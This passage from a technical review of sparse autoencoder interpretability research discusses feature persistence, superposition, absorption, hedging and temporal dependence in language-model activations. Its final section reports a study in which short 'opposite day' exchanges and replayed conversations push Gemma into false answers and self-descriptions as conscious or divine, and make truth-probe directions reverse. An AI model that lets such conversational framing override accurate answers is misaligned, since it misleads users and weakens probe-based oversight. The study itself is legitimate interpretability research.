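In SAEs with 512 features, almost every Gemini feature reappears when the SAE is retrained with a new seed, but about a third reappear and still have no match in at least one larger SAE. These are presumably molecules, so a feature can be reproducible without being an atom. At 32,768 features, a feature matches every larger SAE nearly as often as it matches another SAE of the same size. Most of the missing matches at this size seem to come from training runs settling on different solutions, not from the change in size.

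Simulations provide a baseline for the 70 percent figure. With known atoms and the correct budget, Peng and colleagues found that 92 to 99 percent of simulated features persisted, using a stricter threshold and comparing when features were active instead of their directions. Measured by activity, 60 and 66 percent of features persisted in the real 4,096-feature SAEs. Some shortfall is unsurprising because real models are messier than simulations and nobody knows their K, but the gap leaves plenty of room for structure that isn't atomic.

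The second prediction is that SAEs trained on different data share the atoms that are common in both datasets. Peng and colleagues compared SAEs of 16,384 features trained on five collections of texts, and found that 26 to 59 percent of features had a match. For principal components, the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, the median match rate was 1 percent and the maximum was 15 percent. This baseline is rather easy to beat, because principal components are known to depend heavily on the data. Also, only two of the ten pairs of collections had no data in common, and one of those paired datasets built from Wikipedia with datasets that were not. On these two pairs, a feature's prevalence in both collections predicted whether it had a match. A randomly chosen matched feature was more prevalent than a randomly chosen unmatched one 84 to 93 percent of the time. The theory implies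 this, but so does almost any account in which SAEs learn frequent features better because they see more examples of them.

To test the third prediction, Peng and colleagues looked for single features that detect categories in three hierarchies: the first letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the classification of living things. They chose the best feature and threshold for each category on half of the examples and scored it on the rest. At every level of all three hierarchies, average scores were highest at 65,536 or 131,072 features. This matches the prediction, but a larger SAE also has more features to choose from, and only these two sizes had a budget of 128. No SAE could reliably detect the continent from a city's name alone, so the researchers had to put the question in the text ("what continent is [city] in").

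A parent feature that is lost as the SAE grows can return when it grows further, which is harder to explain away. In the 512-feature Gemini SAE, one feature was active on at least 88 percent of words beginning with each of "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". At 2,048 features, the best feature for the letter "a" was still active on all the "ah" words, but on only 24 to 39 percent of words with the other three prefixes, which had features of their own. At 131,072 features, the "a" feature was again active on at least 93 percent of words with each of the four prefixes. The directions for prefixes beginning with "a" also became closer to perpendicular, with the median cosine between them falling from 0.14 at 32,768 features to 0.01 at 131,072. This is what one would expect if the earlier directions had been combinations that shared a component.

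However, the dip disappeared when the small SAEs got the same budget of 128 as the largest ones. This suggests that the budget, not the number of features, caused the splitting. That is good news for SAE users, because the budget is easy to change. The result is less satisfying as a test of the theory, since in the pet example a shortage of features should cause splitting even when the budget is adequate.

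### Months and colors from single features

Peng and colleagues also argue that the curves other researchers have found in activations are compatible with atoms. They took the embeddings of all 366 dates, such as "February 29", and selected twelve month-related features from the largest Gemini SAE. They discarded the features' directions and plotted only their strengths, using principal components. The dates still formed a curve. So did 374 colors, written as hexadecimal codes, when plotted the same way with eight color features. Since the plots didn't use the directions, the curves must come from how the features' strengths vary together.

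This shows that single features can capture the shape of a curve, but it was more an illustration than a test, because the researchers chose the features by inspection and restricted the colors to fairly bright, saturated ones. An SAE that placed landmarks along a curve would produce the same pattern, so the result doesn't show whether the months or the curve is more basic. The recovery principle doesn't settle this either, because the theorem excludes features whose strengths vary together, as those of "January" and "February" would if the date fixed both. Whether curves refute single directions depends on measurements of the curves themselves.

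### Features that change with the seed

The main evidence against a fixed set of atoms comes from text generators. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder vector and its direction both had a counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On one layer of Pythia-160M, a small model, the SAEs shared 42 percent of their 32,768 features. On Llama 3 8B, with 131,072 features, they shared 30 percent. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35 percent of an SAE's features appeared in none of the others. Some of these unshared features had convincing explanations, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE divides up activation space in a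 useful way but does not list the features the model uses.

The recovery principle guarantees only that SAEs recover the common atoms, so they can differ on the rest. Consistent with this, Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequent features were shared by all nine SAEs and the rarest by none. But many of the unshared features were active more often than features that all nine shared, which fits less well with the idea that SAEs recover atoms in order of prevalence.

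Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give a more detailed and somewhat more favorable picture in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on the residual stream of GPT-2, an early language model. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other SAEs. About 52 percent of features reappeared in nearly every run and 10 percent in almost none. Removing unstable features hardly affected the reconstruction or GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many to make up for their rarity. When they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, so the stable features reflect something the model learned.

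The unstable features don't look like noise either. With up to ten billion tokens of training, their share leveled off at about 8 percent instead of falling to zero. Individually they changed from run to run, but together they occupied much the same region of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features had their own directions and 20 more shared a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly. They also recovered the plane reproducibly, but a feature for one of the 20 directions within it reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

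This is more damaging to the atomic theory than ordinary noise would be. Any three directions in a plane can cancel with the right coefficients, so a model that stored concepts this way would violate the postulate as soon as two of them could be present at once. Gerasimov and colleagues say that the mechanism is sufficient to produce unstable features, but that they haven't shown it produces all of them.

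### Features that split

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, studied how features change with SAE size by moving features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. They used SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features on GPT-2 and two more on Google's Gemma 2 2B. Some of the transplanted features reduced the reconstruction error, so the smaller SAE had been missing that information. Others increased the error because they duplicated features that were already there, and they worked only as replacements for those features. Some of these resembled several features of the smaller SAE at once, as if the larger SAE had combined concepts instead of dividing them.

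Leask and colleagues then trained a second SAE on the directions of the first. It split a feature for Einstein into parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. Features in larger SAEs were especially likely to split this way, and the researchers concluded that simply training larger SAEs is unlikely to yield a definitive list of units.

Peng and colleagues would call the Einstein feature a molecule and attribute it to a shortage of features or too small a budget. This single mechanism explains features that split, features that combine, and features that respond to loosely related things. For instance, one feature in their 4,096-feature SAE responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, while the largest SAE had a separate feature for each. Leask and colleagues offer no comparable reason why features should ever become more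 stable.

However, the theory mostly allows for the seed instability researchers have found rather than predicting it. M, K and C are all unknown, so a defender can attribute any missing match to rare atoms, a wrong budget or an SAE that is still too small. The budget explanation is the most problematic. Peng and colleagues infer that Anthropic's SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet had too few active features. If that were the usual problem, larger budgets should make SAEs agree more. Yet when Gerasimov and colleagues raised the budget on GPT-2 from 32 to 80, the share of stable features fell from 62 to 50 percent, and Paulo and Belrose also found less overlap with larger budgets. A defender could answer that the features at low budgets were reproducible molecules, like those in the 512-feature SAEs. That may be right, but until someone can measure K independently, the theory is compatible with either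 result.

The theorems show that atoms produce persistent features, but they don't rule out other causes of persistence. For example, if a model places the seven weekdays at fixed points on a circle, every SAE with a large enough dictionary may find the same seven directions, even if the rest of the model uses the circle rather than seven separate directions.

### From embeddings to text generators

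It is unclear how far the tests apply to the inner layers of models that write text. An embedding is a model's final output, which other software compares with other embeddings, whereas an inner activation is used by the model's later layers. An inner activation may therefore contain intermediate results that correspond to no property of the text. Peng and colleagues describe tests on residual streams as a natural next step.

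The seed studies suggest that the difference may not be large. At 32,768 features, 54.5 percent of the Gemini features and 42 percent of the Pythia features had a match under a new seed, though for Pythia, Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder vectors to match. GPT-2's residual stream clearly has a large stable core of features. But agreement between seeds is an easier test than agreement across sizes, as the 512-feature SAEs showed, and can't replace it.

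These tests cannot check the temporal claim at all. An embedding model produces one vector for a whole text, so there is no next position where a concept could persist. The recovery principle also treats inputs as draws from a distribution and does not cover their order.

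## Experiments on small models whose features are known

Nobody has a list of the features that a language model uses, so the tests on real models compared SAEs with one another. This is a weak check, because two SAEs can agree and both be wrong. Researchers can run a stronger check by generating the data from features they choose, called the true features. They can then mark each direction that an SAE learns, called an SAE feature, as right or wrong. They can also change one property of the data at a time, such as how often two true features occur together.

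### Superposition without correlations

Elhage and colleagues used this approach in 2022 to show that networks can use superposition. Their network compresses a list of feature strengths into fewer numbers with a matrix W. It is trained to rebuild the list by multiplying these numbers by the transpose of W, adding a constant for each feature and applying a ReLU. Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature.

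With five features and two dimensions, the arrangement of directions depended on sparsity, meaning how often each feature was absent. When the features were usually present, the network gave perpendicular directions to the two most important ones and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. Interference within such a pair is negative, so the ReLU removes it. When each feature was absent 90 percent of the time, the network stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. Neighboring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.31, so some of the interference is positive, and the ReLU can remove it only if a negative constant is added first.

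In all these arrangements, overlap between features hurts performance, so the network learns to overlap them as little as the available space allows. This fits well with the idea that concepts have nearly perpendicular directions. But the researchers designed these features to be mostly independent, unlike the concepts in a text.

### When interference helps

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) kept the 2022 network but replaced the artificial features with real words, a setup they call Bag-of-Words Superposition. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out very common ones such as prepositions. They joined the text's records (lines or paragraphs) in groups of 20 and noted which of the words appeared in each group. This gave about 1.6 million training examples, each a list of 10,000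 zeros and ones. The network, an autoencoder, was trained to compress each list into a narrow middle layer of m numbers and rebuild it. The true features are known, since each is the presence of a word, but their correlations come from real text.

If fᵢ is 1 when word i is present and 0 otherwise, the autoencoder's reading for word i is

ReLU( ‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ )

where the sum runs over all the other words. The first term is the word's own signal and the sum is interference. In the 2022 picture, the sum is noise. But suppose two words always appear together and the autoencoder has one dimension for both. It can give each a weight of 1/√2. When the words are present, each contributes 0.5 to its own reading and 0.5 to the other's, so both readings are exactly 1. When they are absent, both readings are 0. Here the interference supplies half of the correct answer, and the autoencoder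 doesn't even need the ReLU. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference.

More generally, if the word lists vary along no more than m independent patterns, a linear autoencoder can rebuild them perfectly, with interference from other words supplying the part of each word's value that its own signal lacks. Text meets this condition only approximately, but Prieto and colleagues found that a network with a ReLU still uses the linear solution when the middle layer is very narrow or when training includes weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights.

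They explain the effect of weight decay by comparing the total squared weights of two idealized solutions; neither total is a measurement. To filter out interference, a network needs ‖wᵢ‖² to be about 1 for every word, which adds up to about 10,000. In the linear solution, WᵀW is a projection onto m dimensions, so the squared weights add up to m, or 1,000 for a middle layer of 1,000. The average ‖wᵢ‖² is then 0.1, which means a word contributes about a tenth of its own reconstructed value and the surrounding words must supply the rest. The linear solution therefore reconstructs a word poorly when it is surrounded by words it doesn't usually appear with.

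An experiment with 12 artificial features shows the switch between the two solutions. The features stood for months, and neighboring months tended to occur together. With fewer than six dimensions, the autoencoder arranged the features in a circle, just as a linear one did. With six to ten, it arranged them in opposite pairs, as in the 2022 experiments. With 12, it gave each feature a direction perpendicular to all the others, although the correlations in the data were the same throughout.

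The real words behaved similarly. With 200 dimensions, their directions formed clusters by subject, such as sports or proper names. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay. Even words that the autoencoder reconstructed poorly were in sensible clusters, so a sensible arrangement of directions doesn't prove that a model stores each concept accurately.

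In the articles, January appears with February and December more often than with August. The months formed a circle here too, both in the principal components of their occurrences and in those of their twelve directions in an autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions. A linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98 (the share of the variance that the reconstruction accounts for), although no two of the directions were perpendicular. The direction for "Christmas" lies near December's, so a mention of December raises the reading for "Christmas". If a passage mentions all twelve months, their contributions nearly cancel and don't produce a false reading of "Christmas".

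The autoencoder uses both mechanisms for many words. When the input contains only "Beatles", it barely reconstructs the word. In real passages, the R² for "Beatles" is above 0.5 because related words raise its output. When those words appear without "Beatles", a negative constant and the ReLU suppress the false output. In an autoencoder with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover only the 522 most frequent words to an R² of 0.5, and another 4,073 needed a non-linear decoder. The linear solution therefore explains the months well, but most of the words this model stores also depend on filtering.

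These results count against the geometric claim, since correlated concepts ended up with overlapping directions and the overlap was useful. The one-dimensional claim could still be true, because the circle of months consists of twelve features, each with one direction and one number. Finding a circle in a model therefore does not show that a concept needs two dimensions. Prieto and colleagues found the same circle and clusters in a two-layer transformer (the type of network behind current language models), but they trained it to list the words that had appeared so far instead of predicting the next one, so its task was much like the autoencoder's.

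### Presence and value

Some circles have a different origin. Prieto and colleagues call a feature presence-coding if a linear classifier can detect a property, such as the word being "cat", and value-coding if a linear readout gives a quantity, such as an angle or a map coordinate. Value-coding features form shapes because the quantities themselves have a geometry, whereas presence-coding features do so only if they are correlated and the model has too few dimensions to give each its own.

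Researchers trained a small network on pairs drawn from the 1,000 most populous US cities to work out where one city lay relative to the other, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver. No pair appeared more than once, so the network had no correlations between cities to exploit. A probe could still read the coordinates of cities the probe had not been trained on, with an R² of 0.98. When the researchers kept only the coordinate directions, accuracy fell only from 97.9 to 93.2 percent. When they removed only those directions, it fell to 22.4 percent. A network that added whole numbers modulo 113 gave similar results for directions that encode sines and cosines, which together form a circle.

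Value-coding is harder to reconcile with the additive formula than a circle of correlated words is. Doubling the strength of a "mentions Monday" feature might mean a stronger emphasis on Monday, but doubling a cosine of 0.8 gives 1.6, and no angle has that cosine. Prieto and colleagues think such features could be an exception to the linear behavior that Olah considers essential.

These experiments suggest telling the two kinds of shape apart by checking whether the shape matches how often the features occur together. This works in small models, but in language both explanations can hold at once. For example, the names of months that are close in the calendar occur together more often, and a model may also need to calculate with dates. In such cases, only interventions on the model can show whether it uses the circle that the months form.

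### Overlap weighted by use

If correlations determine whether overlap matters, then angles alone are a poor measure of interference. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, propose a measure that also takes into account how often and how strongly features are active together. The effective interference between SAE features i and j is

Iᵢⱼ = (dᵢ · dⱼ) × P(both active) × average of zᵢzⱼ when both are active

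Suppose two features overlap by 0.3 and are active together at 0.1 percent of positions, where the product of their strengths averages 4. Their effective interference is 0.0012. Another pair overlaps by only 0.05 but is active together at 20 percent of positions, with the same average product. Its effective interference is 0.04, so the pair with less overlap interferes about 33 times as much.

The measure I comes from expanding the average squared length of the reconstruction, which equals the sum of each feature's own contribution plus twice the sum of I over all pairs of features. Costa and Tolooshams call positive values constructive and negative ones destructive. A positive I means only that two parts of the reconstruction reinforce each other, which may or may not reduce its error. Constructive interference means more in Bag-of-Words Superposition, where it moves the reading of a known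 feature toward its correct value.

Because the measure needs only an SAE's directions and codes, researchers can apply it to real models, where the true features are unknown. Costa and Tolooshams trained several kinds of SAE with 16,384 features, about 40 of them active at a time, on Pythia-160M. In the most restricted version, the encoder had to read each feature with that feature's own direction and no added constants. Such readings are exact only if the active features have perpendicular directions, so training should push apart the directions of features that are often active together, but not those of other pairs. The results fit this prediction. The total squared overlap among all directions rose during training, while squared effective interference fell from its peak.

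Ordinary SAEs have a separate encoder, so they can measure features cleanly without making their directions perpendicular, as in the cat and happy example. In these SAEs, features that were often active together tended to have positively overlapping directions, and the encoder vector for one responded little to the direction of the other. The interactions totaled 40 to 50 percent of the reconstruction's average squared length when added regardless of sign, and their net effect was a positive 15 to 25 percent. SAEs that other researchers had trained on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B generally had even more effective interference. How close an SAE's directions are to perpendicular is therefore not a good way to judge it.

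A flawed SAE can also have low effective interference. For example, an SAE might have one feature for all pets except dogs and another for dogs. The dog feature's direction is an equal mixture of "pet" and "dog". The two features' directions overlap by 0.71, but the features are never active together, so their effective interference is zero, the same as for an SAE with perfectly separate features for "pet" and "dog".

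### Absorption

The mistake in this example is feature absorption, and experiments with known features show how it arises. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, used four true features with perpendicular directions and an SAE with four features, so there was room for all of them. The first true feature was present in 25 percent of inputs and each of the others in 5 percent. When they occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. The researchers then made the second feature occur only when the first did, as "dog" occurs only with "pet". The SAE's pet feature stopped firing on dogs, and the direction of its dog feature became the sum of both true directions. The SAE still recovered the two unrelated features perfectly.

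Absorption happens because it lowers the sparsity penalty while keeping the reconstruction perfect. Let δ be the share of the pet direction absorbed into the dog feature. On an input with a dog, the pet feature has strength 1 − δ and the dog feature 1. The total is 2 − δ, so the penalty falls steadily as δ goes from 0 to 1. This proof assumes that the dog direction can be longer than 1. If its length is fixed at 1, the penalty falls by less, as with the merged French and Paris feature, but it is still lowest at full absorption. Any positive penalty has this effect, so adding more features to the SAE does not remove it.

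In a TopK SAE, which limits how many features can be active at once, absorption instead leaves room for another feature. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in a BatchTopK SAE limited to an average of 2 active features per input, trained on data with twelve true features. However, the probabilities they chose made an average of 2.14 true features present per input, and absorption reduces the average number of SAE features needed to 1.9. The experiment therefore shows that absorption occurs when the limit is slightly too low, but not that it would occur if the limit were high enough.

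The hierarchy does not have to be strict. In a variant where "dog" occurred without "pet" 5 percent of the time, the pet feature still fired on dogs, but at a strength of 0.67 instead of 1. But according to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), even highly correlated features can be stable. The condition is roughly that switching one feature off leaves the others free to take their full range of values. A hierarchy violates this condition, because without "pet" the strength of "dog" must be zero. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) includes a theorem linking hierarchies to partial minima, which are solutions that training cannot improve by adjusting only the encoder or only the decoder.

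*HiPACE* (2026) uses "absorption" for a related failure, in which an SAE learns one direction for a family such as fruit and none for apples, bananas or pears. If k members of the family are active and α measures how much each differs from the family direction, using only the shared direction gives a lower loss once the sparsity penalty exceeds α²k/(k − 1). At that threshold, the penalty saved on k − 1 features equals the added squared error, α²k.

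Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model by prompting Gemma 2 2B for the first letters of words. One SAE had a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short". A feature specific to "short" fired instead. Its direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with that of a probe for the letter S, about a fifth of the main feature's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction. Switching it off sharply reduced the model's preference for the answer S, but had no significant effect when the researchers first removed the probe's direction from the feature, which shows that the "short" feature carried the information about the first letter.

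They tested hundreds of SAEs and found absorption in every one. Shi and colleagues report that the average rate reached about 35 percent of the words whose first letter the probe identified correctly. This is probably an underestimate, because the measure counts a case only if the main feature is completely inactive and one other feature has by far the largest effect.

Absorption was more common in larger SAEs, which, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge, seems to conflict with their prediction that general features return in large SAEs. The number of features allowed to be active at once may explain much of the difference. Chanin and colleagues found less absorption when more features were active, and allowing more also removed the dip in Peng and colleagues' tests. But in Gemma SAEs, letter features missed many words when few features were active and fired on the wrong words when many were.

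### Hedging

An SAE with too few features can fail in a different way, by mixing true features that occur together. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with one feature on data containing two true features. When the two occurred independently, the SAE's feature matched one and contained none of the other, which is the best outcome for interpretation. When the second could occur only with the first, the SAE's feature contained both, with about a quarter as much of the second as of the first. Chanin and colleagues call this mixing "hedging".

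One can check this result by hand. In the data, the first true feature was present alone in 20 percent of inputs and together with the second in 5 percent. If the SAE's direction matches the first feature exactly, it misses the second entirely in that 5 percent, for an average squared error of 0.05. Mixing in 0.24 times as much of the second as of the first gives the lowest possible error, 0.038. This adds a small error when the first feature is alone but reduces the large error when both are present. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so the average falls. A higher sparsity penalty does not prevent the mixing, since the mixed feature fires no more often than the pure one.

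Hedging can also occur without a hierarchy. When the true features were merely more likely to occur together, the SAE mixed them if the sparsity penalty was low. When they were less likely to occur together, it mixed in a negative amount of the second feature at any penalty. An SAE with two features separated them correctly in both cases.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Relation between true features | Hierarchy, or nearly so | Any hierarchy or correlation |
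| Cause | Sparsity penalty or budget | Squared reconstruction error |
| Result | A general feature misses some cases | A feature contains parts of others |
| In a larger SAE | Worse | Better |

To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 new features to a trained SAE and continued training. If an old feature had contained part of what a new one captured, its direction should shift as that part moves out. They subtracted the shift expected along random directions. On Gemma 2 2B, they found hedging at every SAE size from 128 to 65,536 features, and much more of it at 4,096 and below. In one case, a new feature for web page style sheets took more from an old feature for "rel" than from any other. "Rel" is an attribute that pages use to link to style sheets and other files.

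Making an SAE smaller to avoid absorption increases hedging. The same trade-off affects Matryoshka SAEs, whose first few features must reconstruct the activation on their own.

### From generated data to language models

Toy experiments are good for establishing causes. In the four-feature experiment, the researchers changed only the hierarchy, so the result shows that a hierarchy is enough to produce absorption. It can't show how common absorption is in a language model, but it showed what to look for, and researchers found it by intervening on "short". The evidence for hedging in real models is less direct, because it comes from how directions move when an SAE grows, and there is no independent check on what the old features should have contained.

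In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue that most such experiments are too small and unrealistic to be meaningful. They offer a larger generator of synthetic data, with correlated and hierarchical features in superposition. SAEs trained on this data have several problems also seen in SAEs trained on language models. For example, SAEs that reconstruct the data better do not reliably learn better features. One type of SAE with a more flexible encoder improved its reconstruction by exploiting noise from superposition, without learning the true features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same generator, with 16,384 true features and SAEs of 4,096 latents, to check whether the scores that researchers use on language models reflect how good an SAE is.

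However, the generator gives every true feature a single random direction, so its data cannot test whether concepts have single directions. Prieto and colleagues also found that a trained network gives overlapping directions to words that occur together, a pattern that random directions do not reproduce. An SAE could therefore do well on this data and still struggle with a model that relies on constructive interference.

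Scoring an SAE against the features that generated the data can also be misleading. Shi and colleagues point out that a network may itself merge correlated features when it compresses them. An SAE that recovers the merged feature then describes the network correctly but doesn't match the researchers' list. In Bag-of-Words Superposition, for example, "Beatles" is on the list, but the autoencoder stores little about that word beyond which words it appears with. An SAE that found one direction for the whole group of related words, and none for "Beatles", would score poorly even though it described the autoencoder accurately.

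## Measurements across a text: how activations depend on what came before

Those experiments gave networks inputs in no particular order, so they can't test whether concepts at one token position are independent of those at earlier positions. That requires measuring language models as they process real text. Lubana and colleagues recorded activations from two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, while the models processed documents from the Pile, a public collection of web pages, academic papers, books and code.

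Under the prior behind SAE training, codes are independent across positions and stationary, meaning that their statistics are the same at every position. Data can violate either assumption without violating the other. A tennis feature that switches on and off with the same probabilities throughout a text is stationary, but its strength at one position strongly predicts its strength at the next. If later words carried more concepts than earlier ones, but each word's concepts were a fresh random draw, the codes would be independent but not stationary.

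### Activations spread out as a text goes on

Lubana and colleagues first measured intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of directions that the activations at a given position make use of. They took the activation at the same position in many documents, scaled each one to length 1 and computed the cosine similarity of every pair. The dimension at that position is

d = 1 / (average squared cosine similarity)

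If each activation lies along one of k perpendicular directions, chosen at random, one pair in k matches exactly and the other pairs have a similarity of zero. The average similarity is then 1/k, so the dimension is k.

In both models, the dimension rose steadily with position. To check that the method doesn't produce a rise by itself, Lubana and colleagues shuffled the activations within each document, which gives every position the same mix of early and late activations. The dimension then stayed nearly constant, so the original activations are not stationary.

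They conclude that activations become denser as context accumulates, and that later ones therefore need more concepts to explain them. This doesn't follow, because the measurement compares different documents at the same position and does not count the concepts in any one activation. Suppose that by the 500th token each activation contains only its document's topic, and that the documents cover 400 topics. The dimension is then 400, though one feature is enough to explain each activation. If every activation instead contained the same 50 concepts at the same strengths, all the activations would be identical and the dimension would be 1.

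The measure is also sensitive to any vector that all activations share, because the formula does not subtract the average activation. If a shared vector makes up 10 percent of the squared length of every activation, the average cosine similarity is 0.1 and the dimension cannot exceed 100. If the share is 5 percent, the limit is 400. A small decline in this share could therefore produce a large rise in the dimension.

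This matters most for TopK SAEs, which use a fixed number of features for each activation. If that number is adequate early in a text, it becomes too small later only if individual activations come to contain more concepts, not if documents merely grow less alike. The measured rise is compatible with both explanations.

### How much of an activation the past explains

Lubana and colleagues also measured autocorrelation, here the cosine similarity between an activation and those 5 to 20 positions earlier in the same document. The pattern of similarities varied noticeably with position. For comparison, they replaced the similarity at each distance with its average over the whole text, which removes any effect of position. Both versions have the same average similarity, so the contrast between them is further evidence against stationarity but doesn't show how strongly activations depend on the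 past.

To measure how much an activation depends on earlier ones, researchers found the weighted sum of the activations at preceding positions that was closest to it. They then compared the variance of these sums, called projections, with the variance of the activations themselves. With 500 tokens of context, the preceding activations explained up to 80 percent of the variance.

If the variance were spread evenly across dimensions, 500 random directions would capture about 22 percent of it in Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions (500/2,304), and about 12 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096. The measured figure is far higher, but random directions are too weak a baseline, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Activations from unrelated documents would also point mostly along the high-variance directions, so they would explain more than random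 vectors do.

Activations from unrelated documents explain more of a new activation's variance when that variance is concentrated in fewer directions. For example, suppose a model has 2,304 dimensions, with half the variance in 100 directions and the other half spread over the rest. By a standard approximation from random matrix theory, 500 activations from unrelated documents would then explain about 51 percent of the variance of a new one.

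Lubana and colleagues plotted baselines for random directions and for the first token. The random directions account for the number of vectors but not for this concentration. A better baseline would use the same number of activations from other documents. Without it, we can't tell how much of the 80 percent comes from the document's own past. The results for shorter contexts are more convincing. At a hundred tokens, their fitted curves give 59 percent for one model and 55 percent for the other, whereas a hundred unrelated activations would explain about 21 percent in the example above. Real activations may be more concentrated than in that example, but much of the dependence is probably genuine.

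The projection explains 80 percent of the variance using weights fitted to the same activation it is explaining. A forecast could not use that activation, so the figure does not show how well the past predicts it. When Lubana and colleagues trained a module to rebuild each activation from a learned combination of earlier ones, it explained only 29 to 40 percent.

### Persistence of single features

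The similarity between two activations doesn't show which concepts they share, so Luo and colleagues measured persistence one feature at a time. They used BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with 16,384 features and an average of 20 active features per token, which they had trained on Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M.

For each feature j, they computed the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction at every position, whether or not the feature fired there. Let P̄ be the average of this projection over all positions, P(0) its average at positions where the feature fires, and P(τ) its average exactly τ positions later. The feature's persistence is

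Rⱼ(τ) = (P(τ) − P̄) / (P(0) − P̄)

For example, if a feature's projection averages 0.5 overall, 4.5 where the feature fires and 1.5 32 positions after that, its persistence at that distance is (1.5 − 0.5) / (4.5 − 0.5), or 0.25. A value of 1 means the whole increase remains, and a value of 0 means the projection has returned to its overall average.

As a control, Luo and colleagues built sequences from sentences taken from different documents, which kept each sentence intact but removed the shared topic. In both kinds of text, persistence fell roughly as a power of the distance τ, as τ^−β, with β about 0.32 in natural documents and 0.87 to 0.92 in the shuffled ones. At those rates, persistence at 64 positions is 26 percent of its value at one position in natural documents, but only 2 to 3 percent in shuffled ones. Persistence in natural documents was still clearly above zero at 512 positions,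 the longest distance they tested. Features differed greatly in how long they persisted.

These results count directly against the temporal claim that codes at different positions are independent, but they don't show why the signal lasts. The model may carry the topic forward, or the document may mention it again. Shuffling the sentences can't separate these explanations because it removes both effects. The difference matters for monitoring a model because only a second mention is new evidence.

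To measure how much an SAE misses by ignoring earlier positions, Luo and colleagues corrected its reconstruction to

x̂ₜ + Σⱼ wⱼ zⱼ(t − τ) dⱼ

The weights w were fitted on 200 documents and tested on 100 others. The correction removed 0.61 to 0.89 percent of the reconstruction error on Pythia and about 0.40 percent on Gemma when it used strengths from one position earlier. It removed only about 0.02 percent on Gemma when it used strengths from 16 positions earlier. Between 76 and 91 percent of the weights for one position earlier were positive. Earlier strengths from shuffled text did not reduce the error.

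The gain is consistent but tiny. The Gemma SAEs left about 27 percent of the variance unexplained, so removing 0.4 percent of the error recovers roughly 0.1 percent of the variance. The gain can be this small despite the 80 percent figure because an SAE takes the current activation as input. That activation already contains whatever the model has carried over from earlier text, so the SAE can reconstruct persistent information without access to earlier activations. A correction that used many earlier positions, or used some features to help estimate others, might recover more. But on this evidence, the independence prior does little harm to reconstruction. If it does harm, it is more likely to affect how the SAE divides an activation into features.

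### A direction that reverses during a conversation

All of these measurements assume that a direction means the same thing throughout a text. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption for directions that seem to represent whether a statement is true.

They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open chat model from Google, and a set of yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" They gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the activation at the answer. They then trained a linear probe to separate true answers from false ones and used its weights as a "factuality" direction. "Yes" and "No" were correct equally often, so the probe could not succeed by detecting the word "Yes".

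Lampinen and colleagues tracked this direction through a conversation by computing a margin. For each question, they subtracted the probe's score for the false answer from its score for the true one, then added up the differences. A positive margin means the probe scores the true answers higher overall, and a negative one means it scores the false answers higher.

Three short exchanges were enough to reverse Lampinen and colleagues' first probe. In them, the user announces that today is opposite day, and the model then gives false answers to two questions. Afterward, the margin on new science questions was negative. A direction for ethics, found in the same way, also reversed. One explanation is that the probe had learned which answer the model is expected to give, which is normally the true one. The researchers therefore trained a more robust probe on questions both with and without the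 opposite-day conversation, so that it had to find something that stayed the same in both. They used this probe for the main experiments.

They then replayed two longer conversations to Gemma as though it had taken part in them. In one, taken from an earlier publication, a user and a model discuss whether the model is conscious. In the other, a model explains the spiritual power of chakras, which are supposed energy centers in the body, and eventually describes itself as a god. The margin stayed roughly the same throughout both conversations on general questions, but it became negative on questions about the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?"

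Gemma's answers changed in a similar way. The table gives the share that the researchers counted as correct.

| Questions about | No earlier conversation | After opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| What kind of system the model is | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
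| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

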